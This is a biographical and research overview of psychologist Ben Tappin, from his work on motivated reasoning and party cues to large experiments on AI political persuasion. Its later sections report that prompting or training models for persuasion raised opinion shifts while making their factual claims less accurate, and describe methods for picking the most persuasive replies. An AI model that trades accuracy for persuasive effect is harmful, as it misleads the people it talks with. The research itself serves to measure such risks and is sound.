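# Ben M. Tappin: from research on motivated reasoning to measuring AI persuasion

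## Who is Ben Tappin, and how did he come to the LSE?

Ben M. Tappin is Assistant Professor of Psychological and Behavioural Science at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). He runs large experiments on when and why people change their minds, mostly about politics, and since 2024 he has co-written some of the largest studies of how persuasive artificial intelligence is. In an LSE interview, *Dr Ben Tappin* (2025), he called his field "persuasion", which here means changing a person's attitudes or behaviour through communication, and said it spans several older disciplines.

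Tappin divides his work into three streams on his LSE staff profile, *Dr Ben Tappin*. The first is the psychology of belief and persuasion, including why and when people do or don't change their minds. The second is the influence that politicians, campaigns and advocacy groups have on the public through tactics such as targeted advertising and A/B pre-testing (trying rival versions of a message on a sample before choosing one to run). In the third, he tries to anticipate how new technology will affect persuasion, and in particular how persuasive large language models (LLMs) are and could become. LLMs are AI systems, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. He took up the three streams roughly in that order.

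### Royal Holloway and the turn to politics

Tappin began a PhD in 2015 at Royal Holloway, University of London, under Ryan McKay, who works on belief formation and moral psychology. He meant to find out why some people develop religious beliefs and others do not. A year later the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won his first presidential election. Many observers attributed both results to propaganda and misinformation. Tappin thought it important to know whether they were right, and felt that the evidence "wasn't super convincing". By the end of 2016 he had decided to apply the theories and methods he had been using on religion to political attitudes instead. None of the eight papers he lists from his doctoral years is about religion.

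Tappin gave that account in 2025. In the introduction to his thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (Tappin, 2018), he emphasized moral conviction instead. He wrote that many referendum voters seemed willing to accept probable damage to the economy for the sake of fairness, autonomy and self-government, and that many people thought their own vote was right and the other side's was wrong. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one better explains the structure of the thesis, which has six studies of how people judge their own and their party's moral goodness and six of how they form beliefs about American politics.

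The political half deals with motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by what one wants to be true or what suits one's group, rather than on its merits. Tappin ended up less sure than many psychologists that this was a strong force in politics, and called the evidence "relatively undiagnostic".

McKay co-wrote four of the six empirical chapters and still publishes with Tappin. Royal Holloway lists a 2025 article of theirs on party cues, or information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. During his doctorate, Tappin also met David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who both study why people believe false or doubtful things. The three of them wrote the thesis's longest chapter, on whether more sophisticated thinkers are more prone to interpret facts in favour of their own political side.

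### A change of method

Tappin credits psychology's crisis of confidence in those years with improving his research. The work he cites includes a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and got the original result in fewer than half. He also cites a 2011 paper in which Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily ordinary choices in analysing data can make noise look like a finding.

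The second problem arises because a comparison with no real effect still has a one in twenty chance of coming out "statistically significant" by the usual standard. A researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes therefore has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false success. If the researcher then writes up only that outcome, readers cannot tell that the other nine were measured.

Tappin describes three changes in how he does research. He stopped analysing data the way he had been taught and learned to script every analysis in R, a programming language for statistics, to keep a written record of each step. He began putting his raw data and scripts in public archives. He also began preregistering every test meant to confirm a hypothesis, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. He writes that McKay supported him wholeheartedly in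 this from early on.

Preregistration leaves a researcher free to explore the data afterwards, provided the reader can see which analyses came later. It does not make a badly designed study good. Public data and code let strangers check the work, as Thomas Brailey and Edmund Kelly did when they reran the analysis of Tappin's best-known study of party loyalty. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, they report that the results held up, including under several additional tests.

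### MIT, Royal Holloway again, and the LSE

After his thesis, Tappin took a postdoctoral post with Rand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rand earned his doctorate in systems biology before moving into studying human behaviour. According to MIT Sloan's *David G. Rand*, he combines behavioural experiments with mathematical models to study misinformation, political polarisation and cooperation.

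Tappin's MIT years are hard to date exactly. He and Luke Hewitt, a frequent co-author since, both gave MIT as their address on *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, in which they tested whether the effect of a party cue outlasts the survey. In September 2021 he, Rand and Adam Berinsky, also of MIT, surveyed more than 5,000 American voters for the party-loyalty study, which they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 as *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, announced the study on 2 March 2023 in a press release, *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought*, and called Tappin "a postdoctoral researcher at MIT Sloan". MIT News called him a "research affiliate" when it noted an article that he and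 Rand wrote about the study for *The Hill*. His postdoctoral post may have ended by then, or the wording may just be loose. Neither the press release nor his LSE profile gives a start date.

His affiliation on a new paper in June 2024 was again Royal Holloway. By the interview on 13 February 2025, he was an assistant professor at the LSE. He probably moved in the eight months between, though authors sometimes keep an old affiliation on a paper.

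He also holds an early career fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, to study how microtargeted advertising affects voters' attitudes and behaviour. Microtargeting uses data about a person to choose which message they see. His profile gives no start date for the fellowship either, so it is unclear whether it brought him back to Royal Holloway. He held it alongside the LSE post. When Rand (2025) sent a joint paper to his laboratory's mailing list that July, Tappin signed his reply with both titles. Rand now works at Cornell University and keeps a visiting professorship at MIT. Tappin remains an affiliate of Rand's group, the Human Cooperation Lab.

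Hewitt has moved to Stanford University. He and Tappin worked together on political campaigning before they worked on AI. Coppock, a political scientist, lists a 2024 article written with them on how experiments help campaigns persuade voters.

### The work on AI

Tappin regularly collaborates on AI research with Kobi Hackenburg, a computational social scientist. Hackenburg is completing a doctorate at Oxford, leads research on AI persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and is a visiting fellow at the LSE's Data Science Institute, according to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026). AISI is the government body that tests advanced AI systems.

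For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (June 2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write short political arguments and measured how far each argument moved its readers. Hackenburg conceived the project, and Tappin helped to design the experiment and analyse the data. Much of the method came from Tappin's earlier work on political messaging. The ten policy issues and the human-written arguments used as a benchmark came from a previous study of his, and the statistical procedure came from a paper led by Hewitt.

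A year later Tappin and Hackenburg were equal lead authors of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which studied what makes AI persuasive in conversation. Its two senior authors were Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who works at both Oxford and AISI and has co-authored the AI studies since. In 2026 the group moved from studying opinions to studying actions, such as signing petitions, in Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with Tappin as last author. The same year they compared AI with expert human persuaders in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. For that study, Hackenburg designed and ran the experiments, Summerfield supervised, and Tappin and Hewitt advised on the design and the statistics.

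Tappin and his co-authors on that last paper declare no competing interests. However, AISI paid for the study, and five of the eight authors, not including Tappin, listed it as an affiliation. The institute also part-funded the 2024 paper, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

AISI's involvement limits how far the group can follow the open-data practice that Tappin adopted as a student. For the contest with human experts, the team published its code and enough data to reproduce every reported result, but only 24 example transcripts from almost 19,000 conversations. Institute policy bars sharing the rest with outsiders. Transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who had them, along with data on how far each conversation shifted the person's opinion, could use them to train a more persuasive AI. These are good reasons, but the policy still makes it harder for outsiders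 to check what the AI told people than to check the statistics.

### How an experiment puts a number on persuasion

Most of this research uses randomised survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to see different material and then compare their answers. In the 2025 interview, Tappin explained that to know whether something caused a change, one has to compare a world in which it happened with a world in which it did not. Only one of these worlds can be observed, and random assignment provides a substitute for the other.

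In an invented example, a town is considering a tram line, and 1,000 residents agree to rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A computer picks 500 of them at random to read a short argument for the tram first. The other 500, the control group, read nothing. The control group's average rating is 50 and the readers' average is 56. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be similar in age, income, politics and prior support for trams, so the gap between their averages is an estimate of the argument's effect. This gap is called the treatment effect, and here it is 6 percentage points (pp).

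Effects on actions can be measured in the same unit. If 12% of the control group and 20% of the readers signed a petition for the tram, the effect would be 8 pp, even though the readers' signing rate would be two thirds higher than the control group's.

A treatment effect is an average, so an effect of six points could mean that every reader moved by six, or that one reader in ten moved by sixty and the rest didn't move. It also comes with a margin of error. If individual ratings typically lie about 30 points from their average, groups of 500 give a margin of nearly 4 points either way, so the true effect of the tram argument could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 10. That is enough to show that the argument works, but far from enough to show that it beats a rival argument with a true effect of 5. The researchers would need roughly 14,000 readers for each argument to have a four-in-five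 chance of detecting that one-point difference.

Also asking people for their opinion beforehand reduces that number, because their initial opinions account for much of the variation in the final ratings. Ranking many messages or AI systems against one another still requires very large samples, and the 2025 study had 76,977 participants.

The choice of control group matters too. In the 2024 experiment, the control group only gave their opinions, as in the tram example. In the contest between AI and human experts, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the comparison would separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a conversation.

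## What did he find about political persuasion before AI?

### Wishful thinking in the 2016 election

Tappin's first study of political belief tried to separate two biases that psychologists often treat as one. Desirability bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what people want to be true, while confirmation bias favours evidence for what they already believe. Most people want their beliefs to be true, so the two biases usually predict the same behaviour.

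The 2016 presidential election made it possible to separate what people wanted to be true from what they already believed, because many Trump supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. For them, a poll with Trump ahead was welcome but contradicted their forecast. That autumn, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay recruited 900 Americans online for *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017). They asked each person whom they wanted to win and, on a 0–100 scale running from Clinton to Trump, who they thought would win. About half the sample wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Everyone then read a short passage, with a bar chart, about national polls that favoured one candidate, chosen at random. The real polls were close enough to make either version credible. Participants then gave their forecast again.

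In the 811 responses that the team kept, people moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. The team found no sign of confirmation bias. People moved more when the polls contradicted their forecast, but this was probably an artefact of the scale, since someone already certain of a Clinton victory can't become more certain. Among the 370 participants who started out less confident, the median shift was 3.1 points after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. It was almost the same whether the polls contradicted their forecast (2.0 points) or confirmed it (1.8). The same limit of the scale seems to explain why Trump's supporters at first looked more biased than Clinton's. When the team left out the most confident people, the two groups looked similar.

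These shifts were small, and only 62 of the 811 changed their minds about who would win. The paper still called the desirability bias "robust" and suggested that political disputes over facts may come more from conflicting wishes than from conflicting beliefs.

A year later Tappin was less sure. He argued in his thesis that uneven movement shows bias only if there is a standard for how far people should have moved. The standard he chose was Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

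posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The 2017 study had not measured how informative each participant thought the polls were, so nobody could calculate what their posterior odds should have been. For example, a Trump supporter who thought pollsters leaned towards Clinton would have had good reason to give more weight to a poll with Trump ahead.

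### Are sophisticated thinkers more biased?

The same problem affects the claim that intelligent partisans are the most biased because they are best at explaining away facts that don't suit their side. Much of the evidence came from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. In a 2013 experiment, he used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that measures whether people stop to think. The highest scorers were the most divided by party in how they judged the same information.

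Tappin, Pennycook and Rand objected that Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the facts as well as different loyalties. They argued that anyone should be more suspicious of a study whose result seems improbable to them.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a bad one gets it right half the time. Ann and Bob both assume that half of all studies are sound. Ann is 80% sure that a certain gun law reduces crime, and Bob is only 20% sure. A new study finds that the law does reduce crime. Given Ann's beliefs, a sound study had a 74% chance of finding this (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a bad one had a 50% chance. She should therefore think it 60% likely that the study is sound (0.74 ÷ 1.24). The same calculation gives 34% for Bob. If the study had found that the law does not reduce crime,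 the two figures would swap.

Neither Ann nor Bob cares about a party. But if most Democrats think like Ann and most Republicans think like Bob, each side will approve of the studies that support its views, the same pattern that motivated reasoning would produce. If reflective people also hold firmer views, say 90% and 10%, their ratings of the study will be further apart, at 62% and 26%. That would look like Kahan's finding about high scorers.

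The thesis reports five studies, with more than 5,000 participants, designed to distinguish between these explanations. In one, 501 people judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgement they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew to be correct two times in three. This fixes the likelihood ratio at 2, so Bayes' rule shows exactly how much they should change their estimate. On seeing "TRUE", someone at 50% should go up to 67%, and someone at 80% only to 89%. People with high reflection scores came closer to the right answers, whether or not the news suited their party, although the raw size of their changes might have suggested that they favoured their own side.

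Two more studies repeated Kahan's experiment but also measured what people believed beforehand. High scorers relied more on their prior beliefs when judging the evidence. The team found no sign that high scorers relied more on party identity itself.

This does not show that sophisticated partisans are unbiased. Like Kahan, the researchers could not randomly assign prior beliefs or reflectiveness, so some unmeasured trait might explain their results too. Prior beliefs may also come from partisan news, and the chapter concedes that relying on them could be just as bad for public agreement on facts. Tappin therefore called the evidence on politically biased belief in general "relatively undiagnostic". He called the claim about sophistication "profoundly underdetermined by current evidence", meaning that the existing experiments could not settle it either way.

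His second complaint was that researchers usually ask people how convincing or valid they find a piece of evidence, and treat the answer as the weight they gave it. The example of Ann and Bob shows why that is risky. Bob thinks the study is probably bad, yet by Bayes' rule he should move 17 points, from 20% to 37%, while Ann should move only 10, from 80% to 90%. A famous 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues seemed to show that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart, but it relied on participants' own judgments of whether their views had become more extreme. Tappin noted that later researchers who measured opinions directly, before and after people saw the evidence, did not find the effect.

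The moral psychology half of his thesis gave him another reason to be careful with survey answers. People rated themselves as more moral than the average person, and their own party as more moral than the other. But these ratings did not reliably predict how they behaved in games for real money. Tappin thought some of the professed superiority was "cheap talk". Wanting to do the right thing was a better guide to behaviour. In one game, choices shifted by roughly 30% depending on which of two options the instructions presented as the moral one.

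### When the party leader disagrees

The 2023 experiment with Berinsky and Rand dealt with both complaints. It compared people's opinions on the issues instead of their ratings of the arguments, and it assigned the partisan influence at random. It tested whether people disregard an argument once they know their party's leader opposes it.

The respondents were Republicans who had voted for Trump in 2020 and Democrats who had voted for Biden. Between them they covered 24 issues, including the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports, according to Halber, in *Study: Voters are open to messages that go against their party doctrine*. Before giving an opinion on an issue, on a seven-point scale, each respondent saw one of four things:

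- their leader's position (the party cue)
- an argument against that position
- both the cue and the argument
- neither

For example, Trump voters who saw the cue on waterboarding were told that Trump supported it. The argument cited a 2014 Senate report as evidence that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

The table uses invented numbers to show what the researchers were looking for. Each figure is a group's average support for the leader's position on a scale from 0 to 100.

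| | No argument | Opposing argument | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No party cue | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| Party cue, if loyalty weakens the argument | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| Party cue, if it does not | 56 | 48 | −8 |

In both scenarios, the cue raises support for the leader's position from 50 to 56. The test is whether the argument still lowers support by 8 points when people have also seen the cue. Political psychologists widely assumed that it would lower support by less, and the team expected the same.

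The actual results matched the pattern in the bottom row. Learning the leader's position moved people towards it, and the argument moved them away from it by about the same amount whether or not they had learned that position. This held across issues and demographic groups. Tappin told LSE that he had expected people to become at least somewhat less receptive to the argument and that the result "came as a genuine surprise". Brailey and Kelly's successful reanalysis used the same data, so it did not test the finding on new people.

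Party leaders' cues did change opinions in the experiment, but it doesn't show why. MIT Sloan's 2023 press release said that cues work because they contain useful information, and not because of blind loyalty. The design can't establish that, because voters who followed their leader out of pure loyalty, but still gave the argument its due weight, would produce the same bottom row. The experiment is evidence against a narrower claim, that loyalty stops people from being persuaded by arguments for the other side.

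The experiment also favored arguments more than ordinary politics does. It showed respondents opposing arguments they might never have come across otherwise. They saw their leader's position without the justifications that partisan media would normally supply, a limit the researchers acknowledged, and they gave their opinions immediately. Some respondents must also have already known Trump's or Biden's position, which would make the groups with and without the cue more alike than the table suggests.

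Experiments on health messages during the pandemic had broadly similar results. In *Endorsements vs. information*, expert guidance and nonpartisan information often made people more willing to take precautions against COVID-19, and rarely polarised them by party. Endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and those from Trump polarised people by party.

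Tappin has since returned to the question of when party cues matter most. One old theory is that people use them as a shortcut when they lack information or don't want to think hard. Tappin and McKay (2026) tested this in two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, and found that giving people details of a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. Because they manipulated effort experimentally, they avoided the flaw he had criticised in the research on sophistication, where careful thinkers might differ from others in many ways. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the effect of information varied by issue, and that some people may use policy details to work out which position suits their group, so less influence from party cues doesn't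 always mean more independent judgement.

### Does it pay to target each voter?

If arguments can move people on both sides, a campaign might do even better by choosing a different argument for each voter. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found that such targeting could help, but not in every case. The benefit differed substantially between the two main policies they studied, and it was even smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common campaign situation.

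Choosing messages by a combination of traits, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than choosing by one, according to MIT Sloan. Rand told MIT News that the team "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". Taken alone, that undersells the result, because targeting by a single trait did bring an advantage. The study undermines the idea that campaigns become more persuasive by collecting ever more detail about voters.

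Sampling error may be part of the reason. Suppose a campaign tests an advert on 5,000 people and divides them by two parties, four age bands and three sets of moral values, making 24 groups of about 200. If half of each group sees the advert and ratings typically lie 30 points from their average, the margin of error for the advert's estimated effect in each group is about 8 points either way. Few political adverts have effects that large, so the campaign would often pick the wrong message for a group.

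Other researchers disagree about how well targeting works. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, call its benefits "well-established". *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* provides some of the evidence for that view. Its four studies found that political adverts matched to a person's personality did better than mismatched ones. It describes the effects as small but estimates that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

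Some of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. That estimate rests on a five-point scale of perceived persuasion, close to the kind of self-report that Tappin had criticised in his thesis. It also compares matched adverts with mismatched ones, whereas a campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data needs to know whether targeting beats sending everyone its single best message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* made that comparison with messages written by GPT-4 and found no advantage from targeting on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no clear gain from customised messages over a generic one. Present evidence favours the sceptics, at least when the alternative is a well-chosen message for everybody.

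### What campaigns learn from their own tests

Campaigns increasingly use randomised experiments to find that best message, but they usually keep the results private. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman, Tappin and five colleagues obtained an entire archive from Swayable, a company that tests adverts for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. It held 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, covering 617 adverts from 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. The team analysed all of them, so campaigns could not leave out their failures.

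The adverts changed vote choice a little, and some worked noticeably better than others. In the table, "downballot" means contests for offices below the presidency. The spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical advert's true effect was from the average.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread between adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
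| 2020 downballot | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

Adverts were therefore often 50% more persuasive than the average, or 50% less. Predicting which ones would be more persuasive was very hard. The team coded the adverts for features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as negative tone, emotion, new facts and the type of messenger. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive an advert was, and features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020.

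If theory can't identify the best advert, testing becomes valuable. The authors' simulations suggest that a campaign could sensibly spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing. The authors also think testing favours campaigns that already have money, because a test costs about the same however many people later see the winning advert, but the benefit grows with the audience. If testing found an advert half a point more persuasive than the one a campaign would otherwise have run, it would bring in 5,000 extra votes when shown to a million voters, but only 250 when shown to 50,000. Richer campaigns could always buy more advertising, and testing increases the number of votes they gain per dollar spent on it.

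Three of the authors worked at Swayable, two of them as co-founders, and Hewitt had worked there for part of 2020. The company sells tests, so it benefits from a finding that campaigns should spend more on testing, although the agreement let the team publish whatever it concluded. The archive contains no Republican campaigns, and some experiments have incomplete records of who dropped out. Respondents gave their voting intentions immediately after watching the adverts, and the authors expect the effects to be much smaller in a real campaign. Their simulations suggest that choosing an above-average advert over a below-average one could still decide a close election.

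## What makes AI persuasive, according to his experiments?

### Single messages

In Tappin's first AI studies, as in his research on campaign adverts, participants saw one message and then gave their opinion. His later experiments use conversations instead, and the models he first tested are now obsolete, but the early results explain what he went on to test.

For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Lujain Ibrahim, Tappin and Manos Tsakiris had OpenAI's GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican would, to test whether this made it especially persuasive to that party's supporters. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than messages in the other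 party's style or GPT-4's ordinary writing. Participants recognised the intended party only 46% of the time, so poor imitation may explain the result.

GPT-4's ordinary messages were 2 to 3 percentage points more persuasive overall than those of professional political consultants. The advantage came from right-leaning messages, such as those in favour of deportations, while left-leaning messages from the two were about equally persuasive. GPT-4's advantage could just as easily be because the consultants did worse on right-leaning messages as because GPT-4 did better.

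### Does a bigger model persuade more?

Some industry leaders had warned that models would become more persuasive as they grew. Hackenburg, Tappin and four colleagues tested this in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024). They compared 24 models, measuring size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The smallest model had 70 million. The developers of the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had not published a figure, so the team assumed 300 billion and checked that higher guesses gave similar results. They trained the other 22 models to follow instructions in an identical way, so that they would not mistake effects of training for effects of size.

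Each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, making 720 in all. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read one of these, a human-written argument or nothing, and then rated the policy on a 0–100 scale. An argument from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 pp. Larger models did better, following this pattern:

effect in pp = a + 1.26 × ln(N)

N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, a model ten times larger should gain 1.26 × 2.3, or about 2.9 pp, whatever the starting size. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion extra parameters, and the next 2.9 pp takes another 630 billion. The slope is uncertain, so the gain from a tenfold increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

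The formula alone doesn't imply a ceiling, because a logarithm never stops rising. The team argued for one after examining why larger models did better. They gave each message one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the assigned side. This score predicted persuasiveness, while length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. By their estimate, models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody. Once the team adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The two largest models already had perfect scores, so they couldn't improve on this measure. One model with only 7 billion parameters did about as well.

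The team had not preregistered this analysis, and coherence was not randomly assigned, so some other quality that improves with model size might explain the result. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more cautious. It calls coherence and staying on topic a "potential mediator" of the advantage and drops "scaling law" from the title. Both versions cover only static messages, written by models not trained to persuade.

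### The conversation experiments

The 2025 *Science* paper by Hackenburg and colleagues went beyond both limits. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults held text conversations with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 pp relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

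| Factor | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 pp (GPT-4o), 3.6 pp (GPT-4.5) |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models | 2.3 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion | Commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Prompt | Emphasis on facts instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 pp |
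| Model size | Ten times the training compute | 1.6 pp |
| Personalisation | With personal data instead of without | 0.4 pp |

**Format.** Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. This conflicts with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller American study in which interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. A seven-turn conversation can contain far more material than a 200-word message, so some of the advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the interaction. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

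**Size.** This time the team measured size by compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. A tenfold increase brought a smaller gain in persuasiveness than in 2024, though the two measures of size are not identical. The 2024 paper had predicted that static messages would soon reach a ceiling, but in conversation the overall trend showed no sign of levelling off. The team found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which matter most but differ in training as well as size.

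The 2025 results show several ways to make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Model size therefore matters less to forecasts of AI persuasion than it did in 2024, when it looked as though gains might stall once models could write coherently.

**Post-training.** The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the newer one's persuasive effect was larger by more than 3.2 percentage points, the gain the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI doesn't publish its post-training methods, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

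The team also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations brought no significant gain. The team had more success with a second model, which had learned from some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, it chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This method filters a model's output without retraining the model, although the team counts it as post-training in the paper. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 to 9 pp. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The "51%" in the paper's abstract is the largest gain from training for persuasion, as LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) explains. Commercial models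 gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

**Prompts.** The team randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to emphasize facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that political scientists have studied closely did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. The paper doesn't conclude that these techniques fail when humans use them. People may find a machine's empathy less convincing.

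**Personalisation** added no more than 1 percentage point to the models' persuasive effect, whichever method the team used. Models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some experiments also their age, party and other traits. The sample was large enough to show that the effect was probably not zero. This fits Tappin's earlier microtargeting study, which found little benefit from using more personal data.

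### Why facts seem to matter

Because the fact-based prompt had succeeded, the team used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. In a sample, its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The team estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. In their 2026 contest between AI and experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims also helped to predict which humans persuaded best.

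This is good evidence that information matters, but weaker evidence that persuasion depends on the number of claims. The team randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that emphasises facts may also change a model's tone or make it sound more authoritative. The method of choosing between replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 pp each, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.3 pp gain in persuasion, so most of the gain probably came from something else.

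The result still counts against the old claim that people mainly defend their group's position, as did Tappin's work on party leaders. If that claim were right, facts should persuade people less than appeals to identity or values, but in these experiments facts changed opinions more. In the 2026 study of political actions, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that information did not explain what people did.

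### Less accurate when more persuasive

The team then had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of the claims above 50, the team's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. With the fact-based prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

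Among the open models that the team trained in the same way, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore seems to come from particular kinds of training and prompting.

To estimate the factors' combined effect, the team used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, four times the usual number, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

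The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers another possible explanation for the false claims, which is that a model making a great many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

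If that is right, more knowledgeable models should be less affected. But newer models may also make more claims and so run out of reliable facts sooner. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model given the same persuasion prompt made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the *Science* paper. The researchers did not test old and new models side by side, so the difference may have other causes.

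### Do other experiments agree?

An election study published in *Nature* in December 2025 tested the role of facts more directly. Its chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tried stopping the chatbots from using facts. The effect on voters fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

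The study also found a different accuracy problem, with chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates making more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The study isn't a fully independent check on Tappin's work, since Rand and Hause Lin co-wrote both papers.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to this kind of test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. A model that may not use facts might argue worse in general, so the lost persuasion might have little to do with the facts themselves. An experiment on conspiracy beliefs partly answers this objection. *Just the Facts* (2026) restricted an AI in several ways, and only the ban on facts and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened it, so restriction in itself did not seem to be the cause. Belief fell by 3.8 points under that ban, but by 11.6 points when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments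 without any instruction to persuade.

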